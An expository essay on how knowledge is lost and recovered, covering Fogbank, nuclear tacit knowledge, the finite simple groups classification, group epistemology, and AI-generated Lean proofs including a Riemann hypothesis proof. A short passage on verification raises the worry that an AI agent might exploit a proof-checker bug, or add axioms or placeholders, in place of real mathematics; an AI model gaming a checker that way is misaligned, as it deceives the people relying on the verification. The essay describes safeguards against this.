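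The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In its reply, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had difficulties, and that retirements had made them worse. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. In another post, the Center argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise.

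This is partly right. The new plant opened about a year late, which left only half the planned time for practice, and the agency had cut work at the pilot plant for lack of money. But the agency had originally planned two years for relearning the process, so it evidently knew there was something to relearn. It may have had a recipe but lacked people who could make it work. Fogbank is a less clear example than the laser because incomplete records could explain some of the trouble.

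### Can people uninvent something?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew a bolder conclusion from cases like these, arguing that people could partly "uninvent" some technologies, including nuclear weapons (reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). Widely copied written knowledge will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge survives only if people practise and teach it. If everyone stopped designing and producing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the documents would remain but no one with experience would be left to learn from. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

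In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi draw on history and on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Before the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because turning well-understood physics into a working device was much harder than expected. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American design from a spy and still took slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

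These comparisons are suggestive, but they do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build an enormous industry in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to exaggerate their case. People would know that the task was possible, related industries would keep some of the relevant skills alive, and a cruder weapon might need less skill. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials, institutions and political meaning.

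Skills may also decline without anyone intending it. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and some experienced designers left near the end of that period. One interviewee recalled that people began to believe their calculations, especially the young people once "the old timers" had gone. When testing resumed, the results showed that the calculations had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. As with lime juice on fast ships, nobody noticed the weakness until it was tested. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes efforts to preserve its records and to change how it trains weapons staff.

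### How quickly knowledge comes back

One could reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi that people usually recover lost knowledge, and faster than they first learned it. Nearly 300 years passed between da Gama's crew eating oranges for scurvy and the navy's citrus ration, but only 31 between the scurvy in Nares's sledging parties and Holst and Frølich's guinea pig experiments. The NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, about a year after it discovered the faulty batches.

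Whether recovering knowledge is faster than first acquiring it depends heavily on where one starts counting. Lind's trial came 48 years before the citrus ration, and the Nares expedition came 42 years before Chick's comparison of lemons and limes, so the recovery was hardly faster. Recovering Fogbank took about eight years, counting from the start of the programme, but the original development is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the recovery was quicker. The Soviet and British bombs involved learning a skill from others rather than recovering one, but they count against any general rule that the second time is faster.

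Still, earlier success gives people a reason to keep trying. The NNSA knew that someone had once made Fogbank, and Smith knew that something had protected Nelson's sailors. But the cases that come to mind are a biased sample because they leave out skills that disappeared without anyone missing them. People mostly discover that they have lost a skill when they need it again, and then they work hard to get it back.

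It can also be hard to tell whether people have recovered the same skill. The NNSA could check the new Fogbank against its design requirements, and Chick could see whether a guinea pig stayed healthy. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools like those of the Palaeolithic, but MacKenzie and Spinardi note that there are limits to how far anyone can tell whether they work the stone as the original toolmakers did. Archaeologists can compare their tools with the ancient ones, but they can't watch an ancient toolmaker at work.

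## A mathematical proof spread over a hundred authors

In the early 1980s, some mathematicians began to fear that they would lose the proof of one of their most important theorems, the classification of finite simple groups. About a hundred people had contributed to it over several decades, and none of them had read all of it. Mathematics should be less vulnerable to this kind of loss than lasers or warheads, because a published proof is supposed to contain every step, so that a trained reader can check it without visiting its author.

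### A complete list of building blocks

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and each operation has an opposite that undoes it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. A cube has 24 such rotations, because any of its six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations.

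Mathematicians can often break a group down into smaller ones. A cube has three axes, each joining the centres of two opposite faces. The cube's rotations can rearrange these axes in six ways. Four rotations leave every axis in place: a half-turn about each axis, and the "rotation" that does nothing. The group of 24 rotations therefore breaks down into a group of six and a group of four, much as 24 factors into 6 × 4. These two break down further, into groups of 3, 2, 2 and 2.

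The four rotations form a normal subgroup N, which means that g⁻¹ng is in N for every n in N and every g in the whole group. If someone turns the cube in any of the 24 ways, makes one of the four rotations and then reverses the first turn, the result is always one of the four. A group is simple if its only normal subgroups are itself and the group containing only "do nothing", so it cannot be broken down. The 60 rotations of a football stitched from pentagons and hexagons form a simple group, although 60 is not a prime number.

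A finite group always breaks down into the same simple groups, whichever way it is done, much as a whole number always breaks down into the same primes. But while 2 times 2 can only be 4, two simple groups of two elements each can combine into either of two different groups.

According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group with a prime number of elements, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
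- an alternating group, which consists of all the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps;
- a group of Lie type, which mathematicians construct from grids of numbers in finite number systems;
- one of 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family.

Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the nineteenth century, and nobody found another until 1965. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Finding these groups was hard, but proving that no others existed was much harder.

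### Dividing up the proof

The proof works by contradiction. If any finite simple group were missing from the list, there would be a smallest missing one. All the simple groups inside it would be smaller, and therefore on the list. Group theorists use what they know about these smaller groups to work out the structure of the missing one. If they show that it must be a group already on the list, that contradicts the assumption that it was missing, so the list is complete.

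In 1954 Richard Brauer urged mathematicians to begin with an involution, an operation that undoes itself, as a half-turn does, and to study the operations that give the same result whether they come before or after it. This approach doesn't work for groups without involutions, but in 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in a 255-page paper, that the only simple groups of this kind are cyclic. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report, Solomon explains how group theorists divided the rest of the work into four boxes, which different people could work on. A group is "odd" or "even" according to the kind of number system it seems to come from, and "small" or "large" according to the size of the grids of numbers, or matrices, involved.

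*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023), a philosophical study of the proof, draws on the historian Alma Steingart's account of how the mathematicians worked together. Many of them met during a special year on group theory at Chicago in 1960–61. They had no central office, and the closest they came to a manager was Daniel Gorenstein, who proposed a 16-step plan in 1971. They took up problems because the common effort needed them solved, and dropped work that someone else was already doing. They relied heavily on conversation and unpublished drafts, so outsiders struggled to contribute.

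In 1980 Gorenstein estimated that the proof ran to between 5,000 and 10,000 pages, in 300 to 500 papers. By 1994 he and two colleagues had raised the estimate to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages. Some papers were too hard even for other experts. Gorenstein admitted in a published review that he had not read all the details of an argument by John Walter. When an interviewer asked about this, he said that neither he nor the referee could follow it.

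Group theorists knew the papers contained many mistakes. They called most of them "local", meaning that an expert could correct them with known methods. Local errors may be harmless, but a few serious ones could invalidate the whole proof. Suppose the proof depends on 500 papers, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error. The chance that all 500 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. For a 90% chance that the whole proof is sound, the risk per paper would have to be about one in 4,700, and no journal's refereeing is that reliable.

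Gorenstein was confident that the list of simple groups was complete, because so many people had approached them from so many directions that someone would have come across any missing group. A colleague asked Thompson whether he would ever find a missing group if St Peter told him that the list was one short and kept him out of heaven until he found it. "Absolutely not," Thompson said. "No chance."

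### The quasithin gap

In a 1982 book, Gorenstein announced that the proof had been complete since February 1981. He was wrong, because nobody had finished classifying the quasithin groups, which fill the "small even" box. Geoffrey Mason had announced a classification of them in about 1980, but Aschbacher (1998), in *Quasithin Groups*, explains that Mason never published it. Mason had slowly sent a long manuscript to a few people, section by section, and it took them years to realise that it was incomplete. By then he was working on another subject and did not want to go back.

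Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually started again. Their proof appeared in 2004, more than twenty years after Gorenstein's announcement, and fills two volumes and about 1,200 pages. According to Ronan's *The Classification*, it shows that there is nothing new among the quasithin groups.

Mathematicians began using the list before the proof was complete. The University of St Andrews' *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* quotes a 2004 article in which Aschbacher wrote that they had been using it since about 1980 and had solved virtually all the major problems in finite group theory that were open then. Someone who relied on the theorem in 1990 was right that the list was complete, but she would have said she believed it because group theorists had proved it, which they had not yet done.

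### Writing it down in time

In 1983, before the gap became widely known, Gorenstein wrote that without a coherent account the proof might end up "buried within the dusty pages of forgotten journals". He and Richard Lyons had already decided to rewrite the whole proof in one series of books, and in 1982 they recruited Ronald Solomon. Part of the job was to prove results that everyone in the field called "well-known" but nobody had written down.

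Gorenstein died in 1992. Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes* suggested in 2015 that Smith, Aschbacher, Lyons and Solomon might be the only people alive who understood the proof. All four were 66 or older. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith told the magazine.

WMI Magazine's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2023), from the University of Warwick, puts the length of this second-generation proof at about 5,000 pages in twelve volumes, compared with around 20,000 journal pages for the original. In 2018 Solomon hoped to finish by 2023, but only ten volumes had appeared by the end of 2023. Unlike their younger selves, the authors knew from the start which groups had to be on the list, which was a great advantage. Even so, the rewriting was still unfinished after 41 years. The original had taken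 50, counting from Brauer's address to the repair of the quasithin gap.

### A flaw from 1986

A computer can now check every step of a proof if someone first writes it in a precise enough language. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) notes that a team led by Georges Gonthier did this for Feit and Thompson's theorem in 2012. The full classification was a much bigger job, partly because its authors had used different definitions and conventions. *FormaTheoria* (2026) says that anyone formalising it would first have to reconcile these.

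On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom released a computer-checked proof of the whole theorem. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code in a language called Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the Lean proof follows the original proof, not the rewritten one.

Most of the mistakes the team found were trivial, but 34 were more significant. The most serious concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which helps show that the list is complete. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that a proof from 1986 depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the repair needed a new theorem and built on Solomon's work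 from 1976, and that Lyons and Solomon helped.

The false assertion had been in print for forty years, which counts against the argument that someone would have noticed a serious mistake by now. The argument was much more reliable when applied to missing groups, since the computer check confirmed that there are none. This difference makes sense, because finding a new simple group would have made someone famous, but few people had reason to reread a long technical paper from 1986.

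### Ninety-nine physicists

If nobody had read the whole proof, it isn't obvious who knew that the theorem was true. The American philosopher John Hardwig raised this kind of question in his 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, about an experiment on short-lived particles. No single physicist had the skills to do all of it, and the work took far more years of labour than one person has. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper.

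Hardwig began from the usual assumption that a person who knows something must have good reasons for believing it. None of the 99 physicists had all the evidence for the result, but each had some of it and good reasons to trust the others. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody knew the result, because most of modern science would then fail to be knowledge. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by relying on those who do, or only the group knew the result.

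A traveller can know when the last train leaves by asking a guard who has seen the timetable, or who has spoken to someone who has. But a mathematician who traces the classification of finite simple groups back through her colleagues never reaches a person who has checked the whole proof. She relies on Aschbacher and Smith for the quasithin groups, on Feit and Thompson for the groups without involutions, and on dozens of others for the remaining cases. So even if she knows the theorem herself, the evidence for it is spread among many people.

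### What it takes for a group to know

The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains group belief in terms of joint commitment. Members of a poetry circle who discuss a difficult line may settle on a reading of it. They are then committed to upholding that reading together, even if some of them privately prefer another. If a member contradicts it without adding "personally, I think", the others have grounds to complain. No member can cancel the commitment alone.

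Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest that group theorists reached a consensus at two conferences, in Durham in 1978 and Santa Cruz in 1979, that the classification was nearly finished. Gilbert's account fits those who attended quite well. It might also explain why doubts about Mason's manuscript took so long to surface, since Gilbert thinks that joint commitments can discourage scientists from speaking against an accepted view. It fits less well the far more numerous mathematicians who only cite the theorem, because they have never made any commitment to one another about it. A joint commitment is also at most a belief, so the experts could have made one in 1981 whether or not the proof was complete.

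Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, objects that joint commitment isn't even enough for belief. The directors of a tobacco company might agree to uphold the position that smoking is harmless, because it is good for sales, though they all know it is false. On Gilbert's account the company believes that smoking is harmless, but it would be more accurate to say that the company is lying.

Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, gives individual beliefs a much smaller role. In *Social Knowing* (2010) he compares science to an organism with a system for producing and using information. On his view, science knows a result if institutions whose job is to filter out falsehoods have put it on record, and if people who need it can find it and build on it. Bird imagines a Dr N., who publishes a sound discovery in a minor journal. Years later, after Dr N. has died and the paper's few readers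 have died or forgotten it, a Professor O. searches the indexes, finds the paper and uses it. Bird holds that science knew the result all along, even when no living person had it in mind.

Bird's claim is more modest than Popper's claim about books on an empty planet, because Bird requires a working scientific community that could find the paper. By his standard, science did not know in 1990 that the classification was complete, because the only treatment of the quasithin groups was an unfinished manuscript in a few people's offices. Whether science knew it after 2004 is less clear. The list of groups was correct and easy to find and use. But referees, the main filter against falsehoods, had let through papers they could not follow, including at least one that depended on a false assertion.

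Lackey has two main objections to views like Bird's. First, she thinks a group must be able to act on what it knows. Suppose an old engineering journal contains a proof that a common bridge design is unsafe, but nobody remembers it and engineers go on building the bridges. If the profession knows the design is unsafe, it is knowingly putting people at risk, which seems an unfair charge against the engineers. It is more natural to say they are in a position to know, but don't. Second, Lackey argues that evidence in members' minds can undermine a group's knowledge. If every living expert had good but misleading reasons to think Dr N.'s paper was wrong, it would be odd to insist their science knew it was right.

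Bird could reply that people also fail to act on things they know, as when someone forgets an appointment she made last week. This reply helps with Dr N.'s paper, which Professor O. could find and read in an afternoon. It helps less with the proof of the classification, because no mathematician can recall the proof as one recalls an appointment, and reading it would take years.

On Lackey's own account, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), a group believes something only if enough of the members whose opinions count believe it and their reasons are coherent when put together. For the belief to be justified, the members must also still have good reason to hold it after sharing all their relevant evidence and discussing it properly. The belief in 1981 that the theorem had been proved fails this condition. The theorem was true and widely believed, but if everyone with a section of Mason's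 manuscript had met and gone through it line by line, they would have discovered that the proof was incomplete.

### Knowledge in fragments

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell avoid much of this dispute by separating knowledge of the theorem from knowledge of its proof. Anyone can know the theorem by hearing about it from a reliable source, just as newspaper readers know that the Higgs boson exists. To know the proof, in their sense, a person must understand how it works and be able to carry it out, at least in outline. No individual knows the proof of the classification in this sense. They argue that the community of group theorists knew it in 2004, because its members together knew all the parts.

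They compare this with the statement that NASA knows how to make a space shuttle. This can mean that the programmers can write the software, the chemists can make the fuel, and so on for every part. It does not mean that each employee knows how to make a shuttle, and it need not mean that NASA has a mind. Knowledge of the classification is similarly fragmented. Feit and Thompson knew how to deal with groups without involutions, and Aschbacher and Smith knew how to deal with quasithin groups. A few people at the centre also knew how the pieces fitted together.

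Without this last kind of knowledge, the proof would be a mere sum by Wimsatt's test. If the hundred authors had moved to separate islands in 2004, each would still have understood his own papers, but none could have told whether the papers covered every case. Gorenstein, who probably had the best overview, could not estimate the proof's length to within several thousand pages.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell mention a difficulty for this account in a footnote. Several of the proof's authors, including Gorenstein, had died by 2004, and there may have been parts of the proof that no living group theorist understood. In that case, they suggest, the community that knows the proof would have to include its dead members. That is hard to accept, because this sort of knowledge consists largely in being able to do things, such as explain or repair a lemma, which a dead mathematician can't do. It seems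 better to say that if no living group theorist understood some part, the community still had a record of it but had lost the knowledge.

They care a great deal about whether a proof is fixable, meaning that experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. Whether a proof is fixable therefore depends on which experts are alive. The flawed 1986 proof seems to fail this test because the repair needed a new theorem, though it is a borderline case if most of the ideas were already in Solomon's work. Either way, it could easily have been too late to ask the experts, but Lyons and Solomon were still able to help in 2026, forty years after the flawed proof appeared.

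Some philosophers of mathematics, including Thomas Tymoczko, have held that a mathematician must be able to survey the whole of a proof and so come to know its conclusion. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell reply that anyone who insists on this must deny that group theorists had proved the classification. One could instead drop the requirement or, as they prefer, let a community meet it, with different people surveying different parts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom they quote, was willing to consider that the classification had not been proved, and complained that the proof still seemed to rely on papers that cite papers that were never published.

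### Who understands it

A person may know that the list of finite simple groups is complete without knowing why there are exactly 26 exceptions. WMI Magazine retells a joke in which a professor forbids a student to use any result whose proof the student doesn't understand, then drops the rule on learning that the thesis relies on the classification of finite simple groups.

*On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the American geometer William Thurston, is the best-known account of what such understanding involves. Thurston thought that mathematicians exist to help people understand mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of this. As an example, he listed many ways to think about the derivative in calculus, including as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object and the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. A student can learn the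 formal definition in a minute, but may need years to learn all these ways of thinking and to move easily between them. Thurston believed that mathematicians pass them on mostly by talking, and that knowledge of a subject resides in the community of people who think about it, which papers support but cannot replace.

Thurston had seen a mathematical community disappear. As a graduate student in the early 1970s, he began working on foliations, ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a closed book. He quickly proved several spectacular theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising their students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the subject. He soon moved on too. Twenty years later, he thought few people understood foliations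 as well as the specialists once had, although the papers were in the library and many interesting questions were still open.

He gave two reasons. His papers followed the usual style, which assumes that readers already share the author's background, so newcomers found them forbidding. He had also supposed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they mostly wanted to understand things for themselves and get credit for their own theorems. When he turned to three-dimensional geometry, he therefore put much more effort into teaching people how he thought and left them plenty to prove, and that field flourished.

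Thurston had his own conduct to defend. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, readers often forget that he was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a great result in geometry without publishing a full proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but insisted that the ultimate goal was a proof in the written record. The quasithin affair supports them. The specialists of 1981 talked to one another constantly and understood their subject as well as anyone ever has, yet they believed in a proof that didn't exist.

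His story about foliations is one man's explanation of why other people moved to other work, and they may have had reasons they did not tell him. But finite group theory seems to have had a similar problem. A young mathematician in the 1960s could hope to discover a new simple group. By 2004, according to Aschbacher, almost every major question from before 1980 had been answered, an impressive result that left graduate students with less reason to enter the field.

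The second-generation proof addresses one of Thurston's two reasons by including the background that the original papers took for granted. It can do less about the other, because a student could spend years working through all twelve volumes without proving anything new, even though she would then understand the classification better than almost anyone alive.

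## A correct proof that nobody yet understands

The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof that even its author cannot fully explain, whereas the parts of the classification proof, though scattered, had authors who could explain them. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model, Claude. On 20 November he released the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, the language Axiom had used for the classification.

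Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. It states that, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only at numbers whose real part is exactly ½. Because the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close to its expected value as anyone could hope (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

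Alpöge's archive has 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it probably contains more Lean code than people had ever written. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

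A mathematician who read ten of those pages every working day, 250 days a year, would need a century to finish, so nobody could live long enough to read Alpöge's proof as it first stood. One determined person could have read the original proof of the classification, which would take four to six years at the same rate, going by Gorenstein's last estimate of its length. Reading the code at five seconds a line would take about twelve years of eight-hour days, and five seconds is not long enough to understand a line of Lean.

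### The outline of the argument

The plan of the proof is much simpler than its length suggests. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, divides the proof into three stages.

The first stage shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below a limit only a little larger than the square root of x, throughout long stretches of numbers that occur arbitrarily far out. The second stage shows that a zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push these sums past the limit. A zero with real part 0.7, for example, would contribute a term that grows roughly like x^0.7. When x is 10²⁰, that is about 10¹⁴, while x^0.51 is less than 2 × 10¹⁰. The third stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a mirror image with real part 0.7, so if there are no zeros to the right of ½, there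 are none to the left either, apart from those at the negative even numbers.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. According to Maier, Alpöge described it as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. That method depends on polynomials with a zero repeated many times at one point, just as x³ has a zero repeated three times at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea of imitating these repeated zeros with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For the primes up to x, the chain has about √x links, or about a thousand when x is a million.

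### How a computer checks a proof

A proof in Lean consists of steps so small that the kernel, a small program within Lean, can test each one against fixed rules. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, uses the rules for addition. By these rules, 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, which is the number after 2 + 0, and 2 + 0 is 2. So 2 + 2 is two places after 2, which is 4. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, and nobody has to follow the argument for the test to work.

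Someone could cheat crudely by adding the Riemann hypothesis to the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, or by filling a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Volunteers searched Alpöge's files for both and found neither.

Other problems are harder to spot. Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, spent a day checking Alpöge's proof against them. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed on all four.

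Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. As a warning, Buzzard gave a faulty version in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. It looks right, but it is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Alpöge avoided such mistakes by using the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed.

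Dozens of people reported that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. This took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

People then had to check that the code proved the right theorem. A line somewhere in the 175,187 files could have redefined the zeta function as something easier to handle. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that stated the theorem using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

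Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that this worry had become pressing in 2026 because AI models had got very good at finding bugs. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner had also just written a checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false statement as proved, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

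All the checkers that could process the proof accepted it. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche took three minutes and fifteen seconds on a large computer at MIT.

### Twenty lines for people to read

No program can check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people still had to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for all five of Alpöge's theorems, or 24 with the list of axioms. One of the five is the hypothesis as worded in Mathlib, and another is its generalised form for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

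Mathlib's version is a single sentence: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, −2 would be a counterexample. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. David Loeffler, who helped write the construction, did not exclude 1 when he first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with a real part of 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The missing exception turned out to make no difference, but it took people who knew what Riemann had meant to see that it might.

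Some theorems have statements that are harder to read. Buzzard notes that Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence, since a statement that left out a group would be false and so impossible to prove, but it is less direct than an expert reading one sentence.

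### Whether it counts as a proof

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, think mathematicians should hesitate to call even a correct argument a proof if nobody yet understands it. In *After Math* (2026), they had already asked in September whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess and Go. They were responding to an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

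De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. They reason that a mathematician who has a proof of a theorem need not take anyone's word for it, because in principle she can go through the argument herself. For most of history she could do this only if people could grasp the ideas in the proof and explain them to one another. Philosophers usually say that ordinary proofs are reliable because someone could convert them into complete formal ones, and so they treat the formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI is a reason for mathematicians to reconsider that ideal. Alpöge's code settles whether the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't help a human reader understand why.

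They are right about what is missing, but it is less clear that a proof has to supply it. Anyone with the right computer can check the Lean proof. Doing so requires trusting the checker and the machine it runs on, but not Alpöge, Claude or the people at MIT. A mathematician who cited the classification in 2005 was worse off in this respect, because she had to rely on referees who could not always follow what they had approved.

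Intelligible arguments can also be wrong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months reading the draft. Within about eight hours, people who had gone through it with AI models were writing to Vakil to point out problems. De Toffoli and Duede could rightly reply that a draft with a serious mistake isn't a proof on anyone's definition, but a manuscript can still be intelligible or correct without being both.

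On the opposing view, a correct and checkable proof adds to public knowledge however anyone found it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to Torres, expected Alpöge's proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, although he thought that extracting the ideas would take years. The case for this view is strongest when one looks at what people can already do with the result. Thousands of published theorems begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and their authors can now drop the assumption. (Some assume it for wider families of functions than Alpöge dealt with, and those remain conditional.)

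Maier gives an example of using the proof without understanding it. Under Robin's inequality, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ × n × ln ln n for every whole number n above 5,040, where e^γ is about 1.781. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880. Mathematicians had long known that the inequality holds for every such n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and somebody had already written that equivalence in Lean. Volunteers combined it with Alpöge's proof to prove the inequality.

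Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, treated understanding as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results that Alpöge had announced that day, two of them with other mathematicians, from most to least "digested". The first was a readable proof that speeds can become infinite in an idealised fluid without friction. The second was a similar proof for fluids with friction. People could technically read it and its strategy was broadly clear, but it still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. All three results had formal versions, so the ranking did not reflect how certain they were.

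Tao's ordering seems more useful than a definition of proof that Alpöge's code either meets or fails, because a theorem can move up the list as people work on it, even if it was already proved. Tao also noted that in this case mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.

The logician Jeremy Avigad was fairly cheerful about mathematicians' prospects in *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026), a guest post published on Tao's blog six weeks before the Riemann proof. He opened with the philosopher Howard Stein's remark that mathematics went through a second birth in the nineteenth century. He objected to a narrow view of what mathematicians do, and found his colleagues' response to AI generally positive even though everyone expected their working lives to change. Mathematicians have lost a good part of their job if it is only to settle conjectures. But Thurston believed their job is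 to help people understand mathematics, and in that case the proof has given number theorists a great deal of new work.

### When the code and the prose disagree

Some of that work will consist of turning code into prose, and a computer's check of the code does not necessarily apply to the prose. Torres describes a paper from October 2026, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written proof that OpenAI had published for its Navier–Stokes result with the Lean proof released alongside it. They found that the two did not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but someone who studies the written version is studying a different argument, which no computer has checked.

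In October, OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code. Buzzard counted around 38 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. Buzzard called even that impressive, and OpenAI had never said that the code did more. A reader of both could still have thought that the code proved the full conjecture.

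Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof to match. The problem will return as people write explanations, since each one might contain a mistake that the code does not, or describe a simpler argument that fails at a step the code handles correctly.

### The first explanations

Readers began work almost at once, first on shortening the proof. A volunteer project called rh-trim removed everything that the final theorems did not use, but Jay reports that this cut only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version would not compile. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite that he made with colleagues and Claude. Its most compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and a more readable one has about 300,000.

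Assuming the same ratio of code to prose as in the original, Jay estimated that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, which would take about six months to read at ten pages a day. The estimate is probably too low, because Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to be as short as possible, and dense code needs more explanation. On the same assumption, the readable edition would come to about 5,100 pages and take two years to read. In five days, a proof too long for anyone to read in a lifetime had become one that a graduate student could attempt to read in either edition.

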